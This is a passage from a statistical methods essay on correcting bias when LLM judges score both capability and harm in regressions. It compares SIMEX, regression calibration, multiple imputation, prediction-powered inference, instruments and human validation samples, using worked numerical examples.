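γ − βs Var(X) / {Var(Z) Var(X) − s²}.

Their theorem states that SIMEX makes the bias larger if and only if the second denominator is smaller in absolute value than the first. This condition always holds when the error variance is no larger than the variance of true quality.

In the running example, suppose length has variance 1, no effect on harm and a correlation of 0.3 with the judge's error. The naive coefficient on length is −0.07, and SIMEX moves it further from zero, to −0.11. Of two answers with the same judged score, the longer one probably has lower true quality and so does less harm, which the regression attributes to length. SIMEX does much better on the capability slope, which it raises from 0.34 to 0.52. An analyst who cares only about that slope could accept this result, but one who wants to compare developers or release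 dates could not.

SIMEX fails here because adding noise to the scores reduces the bias in the coefficient on length. The regression gives noisier scores less weight, so the coefficient on length adjusts less for their tilt toward long answers. SIMEX extrapolates this trend back to less noise, where the bias is larger.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that predicted house values in the Boston area. They invented an outcome that depended on house value and a control variable, and gave the control a correlation of 0.3 with the prediction error. The true coefficient on the control was 1.0, but over 100 rounds the naive estimate averaged 0.483 and the SIMEX estimate averaged 0.401. Their own method, which uses some of the trees to correct the errors of others, averaged 0.837.

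In the same simulation, SIMEX lowered the coefficient on house value itself from 0.588 to 0.513, when the true value was 0.5. This is puzzling, because adding independent noise always shrinks such a coefficient, so textbook SIMEX can only make it larger. Yang and colleagues take their implementation from an earlier paper, and it presumably includes a further adjustment, but the theorem doesn't depend on their implementation.

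Yang and colleagues say that their theorem requires slightly stricter conditions when the covariate is also related to true quality. In the release-date example, the date correlates at 0.8 with quality and has no effect of its own. If the date also correlates at 0.1 with the judge's error, its naive coefficient is 0.22 and SIMEX changes it to −0.15, so the bias shrinks but switches sign. If the correlation with the error is 0.2, SIMEX changes the coefficient from 0.21 to −0.62, and the bias grows.

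Calibration from replicates has the same weakness, because the judge overrates long answers on every run. In the length example, it gives −0.11. Calibration on a validation sample gives the correct values, 0.5 for capability and 0 for length, provided the calibration equation includes length. If the analyst leaves length out of every equation and longer answers do more harm, the problem becomes one of shared error, with c = γs.

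The theorem requires errors whose average differs, but one of Yang and colleagues' examples of correlated errors, a credit-scoring model that predicts older people's scores more accurately, describes errors that differ in size. A judge that is noisier on long answers, without overrating or underrating them on average, doesn't bias either correction in a straight-line regression, as long as the analyst uses the average error variance.

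### Which corrections survive

| Case | True value | No correction | SIMEX or replicates | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compresses quality: slope | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Judge scores both capability and harm, or marks down refusals: slope | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False acceptance rises with capability: gap between agents | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.55, with the weaker agent's error rates | 0.40, with each agent's own error rates |
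| Error correlated with length: coefficient on length | 0 | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0, if the calibration includes length |

In all four rows, correcting only for noise or with borrowed error rates leaves the estimate further from the truth than no correction. Such a correction would still improve the estimate if the judge were very noisy and its compression mild. Real judges can also make several of these errors at once. In Ivey and colleagues' interview study, for instance, SIMEX increased the coefficient on relevance by 43%, and part of that increase may be shared error that SIMEX enlarged.

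### Sensitivity analysis without human labels

An analyst without human grades can still work out which true slopes are compatible with her data. She observes the naive slope b and the variance of the scores, and she has to assume values for a₁, c and Var(U). Solving the formula for the naive slope gives

β = a₁ × [b Var(W) − c] / [Var(W) − Var(U)].

In the running example, b is 0.333, Var(W) is 1.5 and Var(U) is 0.5, so the formula reduces to a₁(0.5 − c).

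| a₁ | c = −0.2 | c = −0.1 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The slope could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.84, but it is positive throughout, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. As long as better outputs get higher scores on average, a₁ is positive and can only rescale the slope. Only c can change the slope's sign, and only if it exceeds b Var(W), which is 0.5 here. Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, this would require an error variance of at least 0.5 in the harm score. If recorded harm has variance 1, half of that variance would have to come from error that is perfectly correlated with the error in the capability score.

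The analyst can choose a plausible c from the same quantities. If the harm score has a reliability of 0.8, its error variance is 0.2. An error correlation of 0.3 between the two scores then gives c = 0.3 × √0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.09. When a rule-based check measures harm, as in BAD-ACTS, c can be zero unless refusals or the harmful action itself affect the judge's quality scores. She can estimate a₁ from studies that compared a similar judge with human grades, though a₁ may differ for other tasks.

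If her only information about noise comes from repeated runs, she also has to assume a correlation ρ between the errors on two runs. Keogh and White propose a sensitivity analysis of this kind. The analyst regresses the second run's scores on the first run's and obtains a slope λ*. Under their model, when c is zero, the factor by which she should divide the naive slope is

λ = (λ* − ρ) / [a₁(1 − ρ)].

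This analysis is close to useless for a repetitive judge. If the running example's judge has an error variance of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.95, its repeated runs give a λ* of 0.983. If a₁ is 1 and the analyst guesses ρ correctly, she gets a λ of 0.667 and a slope of 0.50. If she guesses a ρ of 0.94, the slope is 0.46; at 0.97 it is 0.75, and at 0.98 it is 2.0. Nobody can guess ρ that precisely, so she would do better to assume a range for Var(U) directly.

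She can also replace the grid with a probability distribution for each unknown, draw values many times and plot the resulting slopes. Nab and Groenwold do this for the error variance of blood pressure readings, using a triangular distribution that peaks at the most likely value and is zero outside a chosen range. They show confidence intervals with the corrected estimates because the naive slope also has sampling error.

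The number of assumptions grows quickly with the number of judge-graded covariates. For the seven judged features in the interview study, the analyst would have to choose seven values of a₁ and seven covariances with the outcome's error, as well as the covariance matrix of the features' own errors. Keogh and White call the multivariate version impractical, and *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* reports that nobody has yet published a detailed framework for 20 or more error-prone variables.

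## Correcting dependent error with human labels and second measurements

Human grades can correct for judge errors that depend on harm or on the graded model, but only if the analyst uses them differently than in ordinary regression calibration. Ordinary calibration estimates how true quality relates to the judged score, and assumes that knowing the harm would add nothing to that relationship. Most of the methods below drop that assumption, but they need human grades for responses whose harm the analyst has also measured, so she can't borrow a calibration equation from another study.

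### Imputing quality from the score and the harm

Multiple imputation treats true quality, X, as missing data. In the human-graded sample, the analyst regresses X on the judged score W, the covariates Z and the harm Y. For every other response, she draws X at random from the distribution that this regression predicts, and then runs the harm regression on the completed data. She repeats this perhaps 20 times, varying the imputation coefficients slightly each time to reflect their uncertainty, and averages the slopes. Her standard error combines sampling error with the variation in the slope between rounds.

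Using harm to predict quality removes the bias, although it may look circular. For the judge that marks down refusals, the true slope is 0, the naive slope is 0.13 and ordinary calibration gives 0.20. Among responses with the same score, the harmless ones are more likely to be refusals, so their true quality tends to be higher than the score indicates. If harm has variance 1, the imputation equation is X̂ = 0.685W − 0.137Y, and the slope from the imputed data is zero.

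The random draw matters as well. In the running example, where the error is classical, the prediction equation is X̂ = 0.6W + 0.2Y. If the analyst plugs in the predicted means, the slope is 0.71 instead of 0.5, because each prediction contains some of the harm it is supposed to explain and the predictions have a variance of only 0.7, while true quality has a variance of 1. Random draws restore the missing 0.3 of variance and bring the slope back to 0.5. If she draws at random but leaves harm out of the prediction equation, she gets 0.333, the same as the naive slope.

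Ordinary calibration can make estimates worse in this situation, as a medical example shows. In *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) used waist circumference in place of visceral fat, which requires an MRI scan, to explain insulin resistance. With the scans, insulin resistance was 27% higher per standard deviation of visceral fat. The estimate was 30% with waist circumference and 67% after ordinary calibration. The likely reason is that waist circumference also reflects fat under the skin, which is related to insulin resistance. In a simulation with differential error, the uncorrected slope was 25% too large, and three versions of regression calibration made it 35–76% too large.

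Nab and colleagues suggest multiple imputation for such cases. They cite earlier simulations in which multiple imputation was generally less biased than regression calibration but sometimes more variable. It also requires a correct imputation model. For example, if the judge penalises refusals only on some types of task, the model has to include the interaction between refusal and task type.

### Subtracting the error in recorded harm

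When one judge scores both capability and harm, the analyst can also extend regression calibration. Suppose recorded harm is Y + V, where V is the judge's error. The average of V may not be zero among responses with the same W and Z, and ordinary calibration attributes that average to capability. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (Shaw, He and Shepherd, 2018) estimates the average of V given W and Z, subtracts it from recorded harm, and regresses the result on X̂ and Z.

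In the earlier example, the errors in the two scores have a covariance of 0.2 and W has a variance of 1.5, so the estimated error in harm is 0.133W. If capability has no effect, recorded harm rises by 0.133 per point of W, and subtracting the estimated error leaves a slope of zero. If the true slope is 0.5, recorded harm rises by 0.467 per point of W. Subtracting the estimated error leaves a slope of 0.333, and replacing W with X̂ = 0.667W then recovers the true slope of 0.5.

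The analyst can estimate the error covariance from repeated runs by taking half the covariance between the run-to-run differences in the two scores. But if 95% of the error variance and covariance comes from mistakes the judge repeats in every run, the differences capture only 0.01 of the 0.2 error covariance, and the corrected slope is still 0.13 when the true slope is zero.

Human grades of both quality and harm on a subset of responses avoid this problem. These grades don't have to be perfect. Shaw and colleagues show that a second measure with purely random errors, such as a urine test for protein intake in a study of diet, is enough. But the random errors in the two human scores must also be independent of each other, so it is safer to have different people grade quality and harm.

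In simulations with 400 subjects, at least 50 of whom were measured repeatedly, the bias was generally 1–5% or less, and the intervals contained the true slope about 93–95% of the time. The simulated errors were independent between repeats.

The method also assumes that the judged score adds no information about true harm once X and Z are known. Shaw and colleagues write that a validation subset allows for differential error, but their derivation still relies on this assumption. When a rule-based check measures harm perfectly and the judge marks down refusals, the method has no error in harm to subtract, so it reduces to ordinary calibration. It gives the same wrong slope of 0.20, whereas multiple imputation gives zero.

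### Adding the human-minus-judge difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI; Angelopoulos et al., 2023) and design-based supervised learning (DSL; Egami et al., 2023) measure the bias from the judge's errors directly on a random sample of human-graded responses, so they need no model of those errors.

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses and people grade a random 200 of them. Regressing harm on the judged scores gives a slope of 0.333 in the full data and 0.35 among the 200. Regressing harm on the human grades of those 200 gives 0.51. The corrected slope is

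0.333 + (0.51 − 0.35) = 0.493.

Because people graded a random sample, the difference between the human and judge slopes estimates the total bias, whether it comes from noise, compression, a penalty for refusals or an error shared with the harm score. If the judge also grades harm and its harm errors change with true quality, people have to grade harm too, and the human slope is then calculated from both human scores.

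This robustness reduces precision. With 200 human grades in the running example, the standard error is about 0.040. Ordinary calibration would achieve 0.027 with the same grades, but only because it assumes that the error is nondifferential. The human grades alone would give 0.061.

If some responses are more likely than others to receive a human grade, the analyst has to weight them. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the formula for a text label that serves as the outcome. They replace the label with

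g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where g is the language model's prediction, Y is the human label, S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the known probability that the text was chosen. A text with a 10% chance of selection therefore counts ten times. For a judged covariate, the same weights go into the variances and covariances that make up the slope.

The analyst can also decide how much to rely on the judge:

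human slope + ω × (judge slope on all data − judge slope on graded sample).

Setting ω to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human grades. In the running example, the standard error is smallest when ω is about 0.9. If the judge's scores are unrelated to quality and harm, the best ω is 0. With a well-chosen ω and enough data, the judge therefore can't make the estimate less precise than one based on human grades alone.

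### False findings with and without correction

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. Their error rates may not apply to a regression of harm on capability, because their labels were the outcome and a capability score is the predictor.

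The overall error rate, which averages false positives with missed or reversed effects, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. High accuracy gave limited protection against these errors. On one task, some configurations with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, gave a false-positive rate of 30–38%, when it should have been 5%. Using 100 human labels and no language model lowered the rate to around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a relative of DSL that sends people the texts on which the language model is most likely to be wrong, reached 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

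That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because Baumann and colleagues counted an effect as real if it was significant in the fully human-labelled data, which often contained thousands of texts. Any valid method with only 100 human labels will miss many of those effects. Analyses that use uncorrected labels miss fewer, partly because they produce significant results so easily, including false ones.

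Wang and Li found a clearer benefit from combining the two kinds of label. They used three recent models on three data sets, with 300 to 500 human judgments each. A DSL-type correction beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and data set, by as much as having roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as many human labels would. A simpler PPI-type correction did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models on a hate-speech data set, so the tuning matters.

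They also found that using the model's probabilities, such as a 70% chance of hate speech, and not just its final verdict reduced the error of the DSL-type estimates by 0.6–4.1% and that of the PPI-type estimates by 3–21%. An analyst with a pass-or-fail judge could likewise ask it for the probability that the output is good enough.

On the third data set, of protest reports, the uncorrected labels had the smallest errors, because their bias was small compared with the noise that the correction added. The analyst can't know that the bias is small without human labels, and more judge-labelled data would not reduce it.

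### A second judge as an instrument

If there are no human grades, a second judge can serve as an instrument. An instrument is a variable that is related to true quality but unrelated to the first judge's errors and to anything else that affects recorded harm. With scores W₁ and W₂ from the two judges, the corrected slope is

Cov(Y, W₂) / Cov(W₁, W₂).

In the running example, this is 0.5/1, or 0.5. The first judge's noise drops out because it appears in neither covariance.

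If the two judges make some of the same mistakes, the denominator is too large. A covariance of 0.3 between their errors changes the slope to 0.5/1.3, or 0.385, only slightly better than the naive 0.333. With an error variance of 0.5 for each judge, that covariance is a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges.

An instrument is more useful when the first judge has also graded harm. If that judge's errors in capability and harm have a covariance of 0.2, calibration from repeated runs gives a slope of 0.70, while an instrument from a second, independent judge gives 0.5. The instrument requires only that the second judge's errors be unrelated to recorded harm. For HearsayBench, where Gemini scored both variables, using an instrument would mean having a different judge score capability again. But if that judge shares Gemini's errors, its scores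 may also be related to the errors in recorded harm.

An instrument doesn't correct compression. If the first judge shrinks differences in quality to 0.6 of their true size, the estimate of a true slope of 0.5 is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, as with SIMEX.

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) constructs instruments by splitting the data. An analyst comparing AI models could divide each model's responses into two halves, have the judge score both, and use one half's average as the instrument for the other's. Canen and Enamorado argue that the method suits concepts such as media slant or emotion in political speech, where researchers can seldom be fully confident of any label. The method needs no new data, and in their simulations the estimates are often within 0.01 of the true values. They acknowledge that human labels, where available, would give more precise estimates.

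They applied the method to more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. An earlier study had found that speeches on topics more typical of women received fewer reactions. The correction made this effect 50–100% larger for most outcomes. As with SIMEX, a larger slope after correction is not evidence that the errors meet the method's assumptions.

The method's main assumption is that errors are independent across observations, but it also requires them to average to zero given the text. The second assumption in effect defines true quality as the average score the language model would give, so any consistent mistake by that model counts as part of true quality. Splitting the responses also leaves the judge's tilt towards each model in both halves. In the earlier model-level example, where quality had a variance of 0.04 between models and the tilt had a variance of 0.01, the split-sample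 slope is 0.5 × 0.04/0.05, or 0.40.

Ludwig and colleagues (2024), whom Canen and Enamorado quote, advise researchers to "invest effort and collect a small validation sample" when a ground truth exists. This is better advice for most regressions of harm on capability, because people can check whether a travel plan works or a patch fixes a bug. Without those checks, the analyst can't tell how much the judges' errors overlap. Canen and Enamorado also describe a compromise by Burtch and colleagues, who use a small labelled sample to build instruments that don't require independent errors.

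Another label-free option is to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from the judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length helped on LLMBar, where length was unrelated to quality. But on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, and removing its effect made it harder to identify the best summaries. The analyst therefore needs some human grades to know whether a preference is a bias.

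### Standardised capability scores

Researchers often rescale capability scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This changes the correction, as *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) explains for concepts without a natural scale, such as ideology or political knowledge. Noise spreads the scores out, and rescaling removes the extra spread, so the naive slope is √λ times the true slope instead of λ times.

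| Method in the running example | Slope |
|---|---|
| Naive regression on standardised scores | 0.41 |
| Instrument, with both scores standardised | 0.61 |
| Random draws of quality that ignore harm | 0.33 |
| Naive slope divided by √λ | 0.50 |

The instrument overcorrects because it corrects for attenuation by a factor of λ, when the remaining attenuation is only a factor of √λ. Political scientists often carry uncertainty into the regression by drawing quality at random from its distribution given the scores. These draws make the attenuation worse because they don't condition on Y, which is also why multiple imputation has to include Y.

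Jerzak and Jessee instead split the indicators into two halves, compute a score from each, and estimate the noise from the correlation between the scores. If both halves are equally noisy and their errors are independent, this correlation equals λ for each half, and dividing a half's naive slope by √λ gives the true slope. This slope is the change in harm per standard deviation of true quality, so compression by the judge no longer affects it. Shared errors still bias it, because they raise the correlation between the halves and make the correction too small.

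### When human grades are noisy

PPI, multiple imputation and regressions on human grades alone all move the estimate towards the slope that human grades would give, which is too shallow if those grades are noisy. If the human grades in the running example have a noise variance of 0.3, their reliability is 1/1.3, or 0.77. As people grade more responses, the corrected slope then approaches 0.385 instead of 0.5.

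*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) demonstrates the problem using 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Two people who watch the same advertisement often disagree about whether it tells a story. Uncorrected language-model labels sometimes gave coefficients closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than human labels did, particularly for features on which people disagreed most. The same could happen with a judge whose errors are purely random with a variance of 0.2. Correcting towards the noisy human grades would lower the naive slope from 0.417 to 0.385.

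Ordinary calibration doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the human grade as an outcome. The analyst therefore has to consider whether noise in the human grades or dependence in the judge's errors is the larger problem.

A second, independent human grade for each response in the sample can deal with both. The analyst can use one person's grades as an instrument for the other's, as *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes. In the example, this gives a slope of 0.5. Averaging the grades also brings the slope closer to 0.5, but it takes more graders. With three per response, the noise variance falls to 0.1 and the slope rises to 0.45. Neither approach corrects a mistake that the graders share, such as a preference for confident writing.

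### How many human grades are enough

The number of human grades needed depends on how much the analyst assumes. The figures below are for a standard error of 0.05 in the running example, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. They assume that the human grades are accurate and that the supply of judged scores is unlimited.

| Method | Human-graded responses | What it assumes about the judge |
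|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression calibration | 50 | The score carries no information about harm beyond true quality |
| Multiple imputation | about 100 | The imputation equation is correct |
| PPI | about 120 | Nothing |
| Human grades alone | 300 | Nothing |

Allowing for dependent error therefore roughly doubles the number of human grades needed. Using the judge still takes fewer than half as many as grading by people alone, though a noisier judge would reduce the number by less.

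The savings are often smaller when we estimate a single model's success rate with a pass-or-fail judge. Suppose a model solves half its tasks, the judge accepts 90% of working answers and 30% of failed ones, and people check 100 randomly chosen answers.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0 |
| Correction with the judge's error rates | 6.5 |
| PPI | 4.4 |
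| PPI with the best weight on the judge | 4.0 |

The second row uses the formula (judged rate − false acceptance)/J, which is less precise than ignoring the judge because dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than this formula in large samples.

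Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prefer the error-rate formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Unlike PPI, it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled data and the test data. But this advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both data sets, and those rates can differ a lot between models, as they did for Li's coding agents.

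Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge with the error rates above and an estimated success rate of zero. At a success rate of 50%, the formula would need about 640 labels for a similar width, while using human labels alone would take 384 and well-tuned PPI about 240. To reduce the number of labels, they suggest labelling a pilot sample of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

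Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that finding enough correct and incorrect answers takes extra labels, because nobody knows which are which before checking them. Even without counting those extra labels, the error-rate formula saved human labels in only six of 56 pairings of a judge and a graded model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the formula. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but the formula needed four times as many labels as direct checking. A judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right about that often.

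A better formula would improve these results only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 80% of the judge's verdicts are right, the judge can save at most 37.5% of the labels. That maximum occurs when the judge rejects every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

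The theorem covers average scores and doesn't apply directly to a slope across responses, but it matters for model-level regressions, which need an accurate average for each model. The strongest models are most likely to match or exceed the judge, and they have a large influence on the slope because they are at one end of the capability scale.

### Choosing which responses people grade

Randomly selecting the responses for people to grade is the safest choice. Selecting those with the highest and lowest judged scores can be more efficient, since extreme points give a more precise estimate of a line's slope. Nab and colleagues found that, when the error was nondifferential, this reduced the mean squared error of regression calibration by 36% on average, with a validation sample one tenth the size of the main data. But it also introduced bias when true quality had a skewed distribution.

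Differential error biased even the regression on true measurements alone, unless the sample was random. The slope was 10% too large when the sample had equal numbers from each band of scores, and 30% too large when it had only the extremes. If the judged score depends partly on harm, selecting responses by score also selects them by harm. Weighting each response by 1/π, where π is its probability of selection, can correct this bias in a sample drawn in bands if every response could have been selected. It can't correct the bias in a sample of extremes, because responses with middling scores could not be selected.

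Stratified sampling works well if each group's share of the sample matches its share of the data. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 human labels. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional sampling and 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Sampling equal numbers did badly because most answers fell into a few confidence groups, which then received too few labels.

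*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends stratifying the human-labelled sample by any subgroup the researcher plans to analyse. For a regression of harm on capability, the subgroups would include the graded models and perhaps refusals. The guide also advises keeping the human-labelled sample separate from any examples used to develop the prompt. If the analyst rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the human grades, the judge will look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

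### Correcting each model separately

Human labels on a random sample of all the responses can correct a response-level slope, even if the judge favours some models. A model-level regression needs a labelled random sample from every model, because each model's average has its own error. The analyst then adds the average human-minus-judge difference in each sample to that model's average judged score.

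Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose first checking whether this is necessary. They calibrated a judge on one version of a system and tested whether the calibrated scores were right on average for four others. The scores passed this test for three versions but overstated the quality of the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31. The reference grades came from GPT-5, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

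A test like this catches large failures but can miss small ones. In the model-level example, the judge's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its error on a single response has a variance of 0.5. With 50 human grades per model, the standard error of the measured tilt is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the test would miss a typical tilt. Correcting every model is therefore better than correcting only those that fail the test.

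With 50 human grades per model, the correction replaces a tilt that has a variance of 0.01 with sampling noise of the same variance. The slope across models is still about 0.40, but the analyst now knows the size of the remaining error, and random sampling makes it unrelated to the model's capability or harm. The error is therefore close to classical, so she can divide the slope by a λ of 0.04/0.05, or 0.80, to recover the true slope of 0.50. SIMEX would work too. Grading 50 responses for each of 18 models takes 900 human grades. With 200 grades per model, or 3,600 in total, the slope would be 0.47 before any further correction.

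If the same judge also scores harm, each model's harm score needs its own correction. Otherwise, a judge that underrates the harm done by fluent models will still bias the slope.

### Replacing the judge with tests

When this much human grading is too expensive, the analyst can measure capability with tasks that a program can check, by running a patch against a project's tests, comparing a database with its required final state or marking answers against a key. These checks avoid the favouritism that an LLM judge shows. They are most useful when there are many models to correct, and when the graded models are as strong as the judge, because the judge then saves few human labels.

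The remaining error is mostly sampling noise. For an agent that solves half of 250 coding issues, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/250), or 3.2 percentage points. Li's agents ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%, so noise of this size would barely flatten a regression slope. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind the analyst cares about, she can remove this flattening with regression calibration or SIMEX.

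Tests can be wrong, however, and they can leave out part of what makes an output good. The database check in τ-bench did not cover a rule about how agents should reply to customers. A program could check whether a travel plan fits the budget and has possible connections, but not whether the trip would be enjoyable. Switching to tests therefore changes X from overall quality to the part a program can check, and the slope on that part may be different.
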